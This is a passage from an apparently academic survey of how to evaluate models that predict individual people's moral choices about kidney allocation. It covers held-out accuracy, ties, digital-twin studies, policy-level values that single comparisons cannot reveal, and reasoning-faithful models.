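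The same calculation works for two models of a person. Suppose they disagree on 20% of comparisons, and the better model is right on 60% of those. Its accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher. With δ = 0.1, a researcher needs 263 disagreements, which takes about 1,300 test answers. Lee stresses that when a study is too small, failing to find a difference isn't evidence that the two models are equally good. With 20 answers per person, most tests between similar models of one individual are far too small.

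Pooling many people's answers solves part of this problem. But 20 answers from each of 100 people give a less precise estimate of average accuracy than 2,000 independent answers would, because some people are easier to predict than others. Suppose average accuracy is 80% and true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Treating the answers as independent gives the average a standard error of 0.9 points. Allowing for the differences between people raises it to 1.3, and collecting ten times as many answers from the same 100 people would lower it only to about 1.0. Researchers can account for these differences by repeatedly drawing random samples of people, keeping each person's answers together, and measuring how much the average varies.

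### Ties in the test set

Suppose a person flips a mental coin on 30% of the forced test questions and answers the rest with complete consistency. A perfect model predicts all of the consistent answers and half of the coin flips, so on average it scores

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%

If the researcher could identify the coin flips and drop those questions, the same model would score 100%. That score would measure how well the model predicts the person's settled preferences, whereas 85% is as well as anyone can predict what this person will click.

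Coin flips also make models harder to tell apart. A second model that predicts only 90% of the consistent answers scores 78% on the whole test, so it trails the perfect model by 7 points instead of 10. The coin flips also add noise to both scores. If the survey recorded the ties, the researcher can give each model half a point for every tied question. The perfect model still averages 85%, but luck on the ties no longer affects its score.

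Researchers who drop questions should select them by the person's answers, for example by whether the person chose the coin when it was available. If they instead dropped the questions on which a model predicts a near-tie, they would remove that model's hardest cases, and two models would be tested on different questions.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in machine translation, where researchers test automatic quality scores against human ones. For each sentence, they calculate how well the two sets of scores agree on the order of several translations, then average over sentences. If an automatic method gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the usual correlation is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a good automatic method's scores into a few broad bands. This created ties on the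 difficult sentences, and the method's average correlation rose by a large margin.

Their alternative is to treat a tie as a third possible answer and count how often the model gets it right:

accuracy with ties = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

In one example, humans give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic method gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which misranks one of the 15 possible pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to six pairs that the humans tied. Three older formulas that ignore human ties give the second method a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78. If matching a human tie counts as correct, the first method gets 93% of pairs right and the second 60%. The human scores tied in 53% of the paper's English–German pairs, which is too many to ignore.

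The same score works for a survey with a coin option. Suppose that a person picks a patient in 70 of 100 test comparisons and flips the coin in 30, and that the model's predictions turn out as follows:

| What the person did | Model predicts the right patient | Model predicts the wrong patient | Model predicts a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a patient (70) | 56 | 6 | 8 |
| Flipped the coin (30) | none possible | 18 | 12 |

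Accuracy with ties is (56 + 12) / 100, or 68%. Because 30 of the 100 answers are coin flips, a model that never predicts one can't score above 70%, however well it predicts the person's preferences. Deutsch and colleagues recommend also looking at ties separately. Of the 20 coin flips this model predicted, 12 were real, a precision of 60%. It predicted 12 of the 30 real ones, a recall of 40%.

Models that score patients on a continuous scale almost never predict an exact tie, so this measure puts them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which introduces ties into a method's scores to get the best result. For a kidney model, this could mean predicting a coin flip whenever the two patients' utilities differ by less than some cut-off. The researcher should choose the cut-off using the fitting data.

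Accuracy can fail to reward a model for learning exactly how often a person chooses to flip a coin. Suppose that when two patients are equal, the person flips a coin 30% of the time and picks each patient 35% of the time. If coin flips become less likely as the patients become less alike, a flip is never the most likely answer, so a model is most accurate if it never predicts one. By contrast, a log-likelihood over all three answers rewards the model for giving the coin flip its correct probability of 30% when the patients are equal.

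### How well models predict people's unseen answers

The largest tests of individual prediction use general surveys instead of kidney choices. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, into a set of short statements called IndieValueCatalog. For each of 800 people, a language model received up to 200 statements the person had endorsed and predicted their answers to 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions. In the simpler version, most questions offered two opposing statements.

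OpenAI's GPT-4o got 54.8% right with no information about the person and 63.5% with 200 statements. That gain isn't enough to show successful personalization, because predicting the majority answer for everyone scored 65.0%. In a version with finer distinctions between answers, GPT-4o fell to 35.6% and the majority answer scored 48.7%.

The statements did contain useful information that GPT-4o failed to use. For each person, Jiang and colleagues also found the other survey respondents whose known answers agreed most with that person's, and predicted the majority answer in that group. This simple method scored 73.7% on the easier version, and a small language model that they trained on other people's answers scored 74.7%. Both methods relied on other people's answers to the test questions, so the results show that a new person's answers are partly predictable when others have already answered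 the same questions, but not that the methods would work on new questions.

Park and colleagues tested their simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Participants had spoken to an automated interviewer for about two hours, and they took the survey again two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the simulations run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

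Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people who had taken part in *Twin-2K-500* and compared their answers with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale's length. That measure gives credit for near misses, so the figures below are comparable within each row but not between rows:

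| Study | Same information for everyone | Demographics only | The person's own answers or interview | Trained on others' answers to the test questions | The person's own repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, easier version | 65.0% | 60.3% | 63.5% | 74.7% | not measured |
| Park and colleagues, attitudes | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, all outcomes | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | not tested | not given |

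The column headed "Same information for everyone" shows the majority answer for Jiang and Park; for Peng, it shows a language model with no personal information.

Of these studies, Park's gives the strongest evidence for individual prediction. The simulations given both the interview and survey answers had a normalized accuracy of 92%, which is less impressive than it sounds because predicting the majority answer gets 75%. They closed 67% of the gap between that baseline and 100%, calculated from the raw accuracies as (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3). Simulations given only demographics closed 5%. The 2024 version of the study became known for a normalized accuracy of 85%, which is hard to interpret without the majority baseline.

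Standard statistical methods did about as well as the language model when they could learn from other people's answers to the test questions. Decision trees that used demographics and the person's other survey answers scored 72.6%. The language model's advantage is that it doesn't need other people's answers, so researchers can use it on questions they have just written.

The two-hour interview improved predictions of people's views on politics, religion and family, but not of their choices in five economic games with real money. In the games, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves.

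Peng and colleagues found that giving a model a person's answers to over 500 questions raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points compared with giving it 14 demographic facts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An accuracy of 74.8% also isn't high on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 4 for everybody scores 71%. Toubia and colleagues used a version of the same measure when they first tested the twins, which scored about 72%. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers, so the twins did 88% as well. Without a comparison with predictions from demographics alone, it isn't clear how much of the twins' accuracy came from information about the individual.

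The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers looks somewhat better, averaging 0.20 with all the personal information, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with none. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. In their example, two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. Every twin's answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. The right order is enough for ranking people by how much they would pay for something, but deciding on someone's behalf requires the answer itself.

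How researchers calculate the correlation also matters. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. Park's earlier study reported much higher figures, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model that always predicts the typical answer to each question can do well on Park's measure, because some statements are popular with nearly everybody.

Most of Peng's weak results come from GPT-4.1, but the model's age doesn't fully explain them. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help, and the best setting raised the correlation only to 0.23. How closely the personal information relates to the test questions may matter more. Park's interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, which the General Social Survey also asks about. Peng's outcomes ranged from privacy to luxury goods and often involved material that participants had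 never seen. Park also failed to improve predictions of economic games, which fits this explanation, but nobody has varied how closely the information and questions relate while keeping the model and the people the same.

Sorensen and colleagues found that a person's earlier ratings improved predictions of their other ratings in all four of their large data sets, which covered opinions, moral judgements and ratings of offensive text, but the gains were limited. A short written description of the person's values, which a language model inferred from the same ratings, kept more than 70% of the improvement. This percentage is a share of the improvement, not of what people do. If the ratings raise the average log-likelihood from −0.60 to −0.50, for example, a description that raises it to −0.53 keeps 70% of the improvement.

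Much of that improvement may come from knowing which group a person belongs to. In two of the four data sets, sorting people into two groups by their values kept 60% and 51% of the improvement. With eight groups, the predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each person. In the other two data sets, grouping kept less of the improvement, perhaps because the disagreements there have more dimensions.

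Later work has mostly added to the doubts about digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes results on the Psych-201 benchmark, where giving an ordinary chat model a description of a person did not improve its predictions of that person's behaviour. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether language models can predict people's personality scores from their writing. In many settings the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default. GPT-4 had the clearest successes, on some traits.

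Those predictions could still have a low average error, because most people are near the average on most traits. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* therefore also looks separately at people with unusually low or high scores, for whom predicting the average works badly. Researchers running a kidney study could similarly score the model on the comparisons where a person disagrees with the majority, because a model that always predicts the majority's choice gets all of those wrong.

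## What a good held-out score does not establish

Held-out answers usually come from the same survey as the answers used for fitting, so they contain the same distortions. Suppose two people choosing between patients care only about how many dependents each patient has. If that number varies at random from zero to two, the patients tie in a third of comparisons, and neither person has a preference. In a tie, the first person picks at random and the second picks the patient who drinks less. The best possible model of the first person predicts about 83% of the held-out answers. A model of the second person can reach about 97% by giving a dependent five times the weight of a drink, even though drinking doesn't matter to that person.

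The second model scores better, but it attributes to the person a view about drinking that they don't hold. People's random habits lower a model's held-out score and their regular habits raise it, whether or not the habits have anything to do with values. Even without ties, a model can reach the noise ceiling and still misstate someone's values.

### Values that concern the whole policy

Some people care about how kidneys are shared out over many decisions. Flanigan and Si prove that answers to single comparisons can contain no trace of such a concern. In kidney terms, their example has two kidneys and two hospitals, A and B, and the person's relatives are patients at A. The person cares almost entirely about equality (a weight of 0.9) and slightly about family (0.1). Equality is twice the share of kidneys that goes to the hospital with fewer, and family is the share that goes to A:

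| Policy | Equality | Family | Utility to this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys to A | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One to each hospital | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both kidneys to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher now asks where the first kidney should go. Equality favours sending it to whichever of A and B isn't getting the second, by the same amount in either case. The question doesn't mention the second kidney, so Flanigan and Si assume that the person considers every possible policy for it and treats them all alike, for instance by averaging. Equality then cancels out. Family favours A by 0.5 wherever the second kidney goes, or 0.05 after multiplying by the weight on family.

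Suppose the person's consistency parameter β is 60. The log-odds of picking A are then 60 × 0.05 = 3, so they pick A 95% of the time. Someone who cares only about family, with a β of 6, has log-odds of 6 × 0.5 = 3 and gives the same answers. A fitted Bradley–Terry model describes this second person, yet it reproduces the first person's answers as well as any model could, including on held-out questions. Following the model would mean sending both kidneys to A. By the first person's real values, that policy is worth 0.10, while the best available policy is worth 0.95. The only worse policy is to send both kidneys to B.

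The more the person cares about equality, the worse the recommendation gets. If family has weight ε, the recommended policy has a regret of 1 − 3ε/2 and the worst policy has a regret of 1 − ε/2, so the two become equally bad as ε approaches zero. (The main text of the paper gives 1 − ε for the worst policy, but the calculation in its appendix gives 1 − ε/2.)

The general theorem covers any priority that favours one answer under half of the possible policies for the other cases and the opposite answer, equally strongly, under the other half. Adding such a priority to a person's values changes only how consistent their answers look. The priority's weight could be anything from zero to just under one, and no fitting method can recover that weight from single comparisons, even if the researcher suspects that the priority exists. Flanigan and Si show that the same can happen with proportional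 shares for different groups and with equal treatment, which requires that two patients who differ only in, say, race get the same decision.

Exact balance is a special case. Suppose instead that the person wants A to get 55% of the kidneys and has no other priority. Flanigan and Si measure the loss by squared distance from the target shares. If the second kidney goes to B, sending the first to A gives a loss 0.60 lower than sending it to B. If the second goes to A, sending the first to B gives a loss 0.40 lower than sending it to A. The person therefore leans towards A on both questions, and the fitted model recommends sending both kidneys to A, although sending one to each would be much closer to the target. The answers do reflect the person's priority, but a model that assumes each case stands alone represents it incorrectly.

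Other priorities of this kind lead to answers that no single utility function can reproduce. The model's score then stays below the noise ceiling no matter how much data the researcher collects. A researcher who hasn't measured the ceiling might blame the shortfall on the person's inconsistency.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people answer by imagining every possible policy and weighing them evenly, which real people may not do. Someone who believes that hospital B has been short of kidneys for years might send each new one there. Their concern for equality would then appear in the answers as a preference for B, and a model that learned this preference would keep favouring B after the shortage had ended. So the answers can still contain evidence of a concern for equality, but a fitted utility would be the wrong way to interpret it.

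### Separating values from errors

A pick depends both on what people value and on how they get from their values to a decision. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Suppose somebody picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients 90% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

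| What the person values | How they decide |
|---|---|
| Kidneys should go to younger patients | They usually pick the patient they consider better |
| Kidneys should go to older patients | They usually pick the patient they consider worse |
| Age doesn't matter | They have a habit of picking the younger patient |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any values, some way of deciding leads from those values to that behaviour. Held-out answers can't distinguish between combinations of values and ways of deciding that produce the same behaviour, because these combinations predict the same answers, including those the researcher hasn't seen.

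The simplest explanation of a person's choices is probably not the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies an explanation. Any program that specifies someone's values and way of deciding also determines their behaviour, so a few extra lines can make it produce a trivial explanation instead, such as "this person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly". Some trivial explanation is therefore always about as short as the shortest explanation of any kind. The true one is probably longer, because it must also specify where the person's values end and their errors begin. Reversing both the values and the way of deciding, as in the second row of the table, also adds only a few lines.

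Researchers don't have to choose between these explanations on simplicity alone. They can add assumptions, for example that people usually decide well in easy cases, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such assumptions are necessary and can't come from the behaviour itself. Bradley–Terry already assumes that whatever makes an option more likely to be chosen is part of its utility. It seems reasonable to rule out a person who wants older patients to get kidneys but keeps choosing the younger ones, as this assumption does.

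Other evidence helps too. People in the study by Boerstler and colleagues almost never went back to correct a pick, so if we assume that they correct the mistakes they notice, few of their picks were slips. People can also explain their choices. An explanation is also behaviour, so we need to assume that it is usually sincere and at least partly accurate, but most researchers would accept that assumption.

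These replies work well against the bizarre explanations and less well against ordinary ones. Someone who picks the lighter drinker when nothing else separates two patients may think that drinking matters a little, or may think it doesn't matter but need some way to choose. Both explanations involve sensible values and a familiar way of deciding, so assuming that people are fairly rational doesn't favour either.

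### When the options or the setting change

A model can also fit because its mistakes happen not to matter in the data at hand. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, 2021) examines one source of such mistakes. To interpret a choice, a researcher has to know which options the person was choosing from, and may be wrong about them.

Suppose a doctor prefers to treat younger patients, and a researcher learns the doctor's values from hospital records. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old are waiting for a kidney, but the available one is compatible only with the older patient, so that patient gets it. If the researcher assumes that both were eligible, the record looks like a choice of the older patient over the younger one. If this happens often enough, the fitted weight for age will have the wrong sign. Held-out records from the same hospital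 contain the same pattern, so the model will still score well on them. But it will wrongly favor older patients when the hospital uses it to choose between patients who are all compatible.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan find that some wrong assumptions about which options a person is choosing from are harmless on average, while others lead the learner to conclude the opposite of the truth. A survey that shows both patients on the screen avoids the worst of these errors, but respondents may still have another option in mind, such as the next patient on the list. The finished model may also have to choose among many patients, although it has learned only from pairs.

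If a model puts weight on features that are only proxies for what a person cares about, a change in background facts can make it predict that person's choices wrongly, even when the options stay the same. Interviews with people who make these choices show that such proxies are common.

### How people say they decide

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 20 interviews that Flanigan and Si later recoded for signs of indecision. The participants, members of the American public, discussed which features of a patient should matter, then talked through three comparisons. Two of the comparisons were the same for everyone and came from questions on which people in the study by Boerstler and colleagues had often changed their answers.

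At least eight participants used age as a proxy for how many years of life a transplant would add. A model fitted to their answers would give age a large weight and predict well as long as age tracked life expectancy, but it would mispredict their choices about a young patient with a short life expectancy. Waiting time was similarly a proxy for urgency. The interviewers had explained that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and four participants counted waiting time only once it reached about that range. If dialysis improved, these participants would care just as much about urgent cases, but their threshold would change.

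Half of the participants used thresholds or treated features in other non-linear ways. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is an enormous loss for a child, and that they didn't want to weigh one child's loss against two children's. Seven ignored differences they considered too small, such as two years on the waiting list. Some features mattered only in combination with others. For example, two participants counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young.

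When the features pointed in different directions, eight participants chose by one prominent feature. One of them used how long each patient would live, openly as a way out of "a spot of indecisiveness". Another, facing the same comparison, thought the advantages on each side cancelled out, chose by time on the waiting list, and picked the other patient. Four participants gave each patient points. One counted three advantages against two, then checked that the more important features favoured the patient with three.

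Some of these rules rule out a utility model of any kind. One participant looked first at the years of life gained and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within two years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 0 |
| G | 18 | 1 |
| H | 16 | 2 |

This rule picks G over F and H over G, because the years are close in both pairs and it then decides by dependents. But it picks F over H, because four years is not close. No set of utilities can reproduce that cycle. If a survey rarely includes such patients, though, the held-out score will barely drop.

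Four participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves. One had said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found during a comparison that those hours might indicate quality of life. A survey taken a few minutes earlier would have recorded the view that this participant was about to give up. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

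Interviews can mislead too, because people may choose for one reason and construct another afterwards, and being asked to explain may encourage tidy rules. Keswani and colleagues deliberately chose two hard comparisons, so shortcuts may be less common in easy ones. With three comparisons per person, they couldn't check whether anyone's stated rule predicted their other choices. The interviews are better evidence that people differ in how they decide than of how any one person decides.

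### Models built to match the reasoning

If people simplify features before comparing patients, a model can do the same. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with two stages. The first converts each feature into a score using a curve learned from the person's answers. The curve may be a straight line, a step at some threshold, or flat if the feature doesn't matter. It may also depend on another feature, so that life expectancy, for example, counts only for patients without dependents. The second stage adds up each patient's scores and applies a choice rule to the difference between the totals.

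Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions, including that the order of the patients doesn't matter and that the answers for F against G and G against H determine the answer for F against H. They tested it on 55 people from the two surveys by Boerstler and colleagues and on five simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews. For each person, they fitted the models to 70% of the answers and measured accuracy on the rest:

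| Model | First survey | Second survey | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model with linear weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model and the ordinary linear one predict real people's held-out answers almost equally well, but they describe the same person differently. For one participant in the first survey, the linear model showed only that dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly mattered. The two-stage model also showed that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The two-stage model was 78% accurate for this person and the linear model 76%, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests.

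A near-tie can't show that the richer account is right, either. The better evidence for it comes from the simulated people, whose rules are known. One of them gave a patient a point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years, and the learned curves jumped at both thresholds. Even here, the two-stage model beat the linear one by only two percentage points (76% to 74%). It also can't reproduce the cycle between F, G and H, because it gives each patient a single total.

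A small example shows how a wrong model can score as well as the right one. Suppose someone cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, and that having any is worth 1.4 in utility. They answer questions about pairs of patients who differ only in having zero, one or two dependents, with each pair equally common. The best-fitting linear weight is 0.67 per dependent:

| Comparison | Person picks the patient with more dependents | Linear model's prediction |
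|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 0 against 2 | 80% | 79% |
| 1 against 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 1 against 5 (not in the survey) | 50% | 94% |

The linear model has an accuracy of 70% on the survey's own questions, the best any model could achieve, because no model can predict the answers in the third row better than chance. Its log-likelihood is slightly worse than the true model's, at −0.60 per answer compared with −0.56. The linear model is badly wrong on the last row, which the survey never tested.

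### Tests that go beyond held-out prediction

That last row suggests a better test, asking about cases where rival models disagree most. Suppose the person answers ten questions that set one dependent against five, with the other details varied so that they don't just repeat an earlier answer. If they pick the patient with five at least eight times, the researcher chooses the linear model, and otherwise the yes-or-no model. Under the assumptions of the example, this picks the wrong model about 2% of the time if the linear model is right and 5% if the yes-or-no model is. In the previous section, telling apart two models that disagreed on a fifth of ordinary questions took about 1,300 answers. Cousins and colleagues report accuracies on ordinary held-out answers, so this kind of test has yet to show which account describes their participants better. The test also requires the researcher to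 have thought of the right rival model, and very unusual patients may prompt people to reason in ways they normally wouldn't.

A researcher can also ask about the same trade-off in a different format. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing two patients with one value missing and asking what value would make them equally good candidates. In the running example, one dependent is worth 14 years of age. If one patient is 55 and has one dependent, and the second drinks the same amount but has no dependents, the person should answer that the second patient would have to be 41. An answer of 50 would mean that the two formats imply very different weights.

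We have good reason to expect such gaps. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported in 1988 that people give more weight to the most prominent attribute when they choose between options than when they fill in a value to make the options equal. The participants who fell back on one prominent feature in the interviews would fit this pattern. A gap shows that at least one set of weights depends on how the researcher asked, but it doesn't show which format is closer to the person's values.

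Allowing ties at test time checks whether the model is confident in the same cases as the person. On the tenth question in Study 1 by McElfresh and colleagues, for example, a model trained on the forced answers would confidently and correctly predict most of the forced picks, but it would not show that more than half of the people who had the option to flip a coin did so. The two formats went to separate groups, so a better test would give the same people the same questions in both formats, some weeks apart.

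Flanigan and Si point out that when a person's priorities can each be judged case by case, being torn between two patients is equivalent to being torn between two whole policies that differ only in that case. A model without ties would present the person as endorsing one of those policies. Knowing where people are indifferent also helps a committee, which can change those parts of a policy to reach agreement without overriding anyone.

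People's reports of their own weights may be a poor check on the fitted weights. Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how one might decide, and many chose "assign weights to the features and add them up" as the best match. When asked for the weights, they could say only which features mattered more than others. Their own explanations had also included thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum leaves out, so a researcher who relied on the description they chose would have wrongly confirmed the linear model. Some participants described the policy they would recommend rather than how they had chosen. Self-reports can still reveal large errors. If the model gives drinking the largest weight and the person says it shouldn't count at all, either the model or the report needs explaining.

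None of these tests would reveal the person who cares about equality between hospitals, because each asks about single cases or single features. Showing them the policy would reveal them, because they would object immediately on learning that the model will send every kidney to the hospital where their relatives are patients. The theorem does not apply here because the person is judging the whole policy.

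In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had people involved in a food donation service train a model by answering comparisons and also write explicit scoring rules. The participants then saw how each version behaved and chose the one that represented them better. Their choice is evidence that they endorse that version, but it can't show that the version is right, since both versions may have left out the same concern.

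Flanigan and Si propose going further by first asking people to say in their own words what a policy should and shouldn't do. The researcher would turn each stated priority into a formula and use the comparisons only to estimate the weights. If an answer was surprising, the researcher would ask for the reason and add any new priority to the list. Nobody has tested this procedure on people yet, and turning priorities into formulas is difficult. "Save as many people as possible", for example, could mean a score that rises with every life saved or a strict rule that a policy either satisfies or breaks. The researcher would also have to ask about whole policies to estimate the weights of perfectly balanced priorities, since comparisons contain no information about those weights.

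Seeing a policy may change people's minds, as explaining their choices did for four of the interviewees. A researcher who wants to know what people thought before the study will see this as contamination. But for a hospital that plans to act on the policy, people's views after seeing its consequences are probably more useful.

### When prediction is enough

Many users of a model don't need to know why people choose as they do. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for an online recommender system. The same could be true of a kidney model used in place of an absent panel member, provided the patients resemble those in the test and the panel would have had to choose one of them anyway. It makes little difference to users of such a model whether the panel member picked the lighter drinker out of conviction or habit. The simulated losses from badly estimated weights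 were also small on average, which supports the view that prediction can be enough.

Cousins and colleagues think that high-stakes uses require more than accurate predictions, because people expect a moral decision to come with reasons they can check. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. An accurate model that misrepresented this person's reasoning would give them the right decision with the wrong justification.

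In the equality example, the model fails even on the cases it was tested on. It correctly predicts what the person says about each kidney when asked about that kidney alone. But someone allocating the kidneys one after another would notice that the first had gone to hospital A and send the next to B. The model would send both to A, unless the researcher had included earlier allocations among its inputs and asked people to make comparisons that mentioned them.
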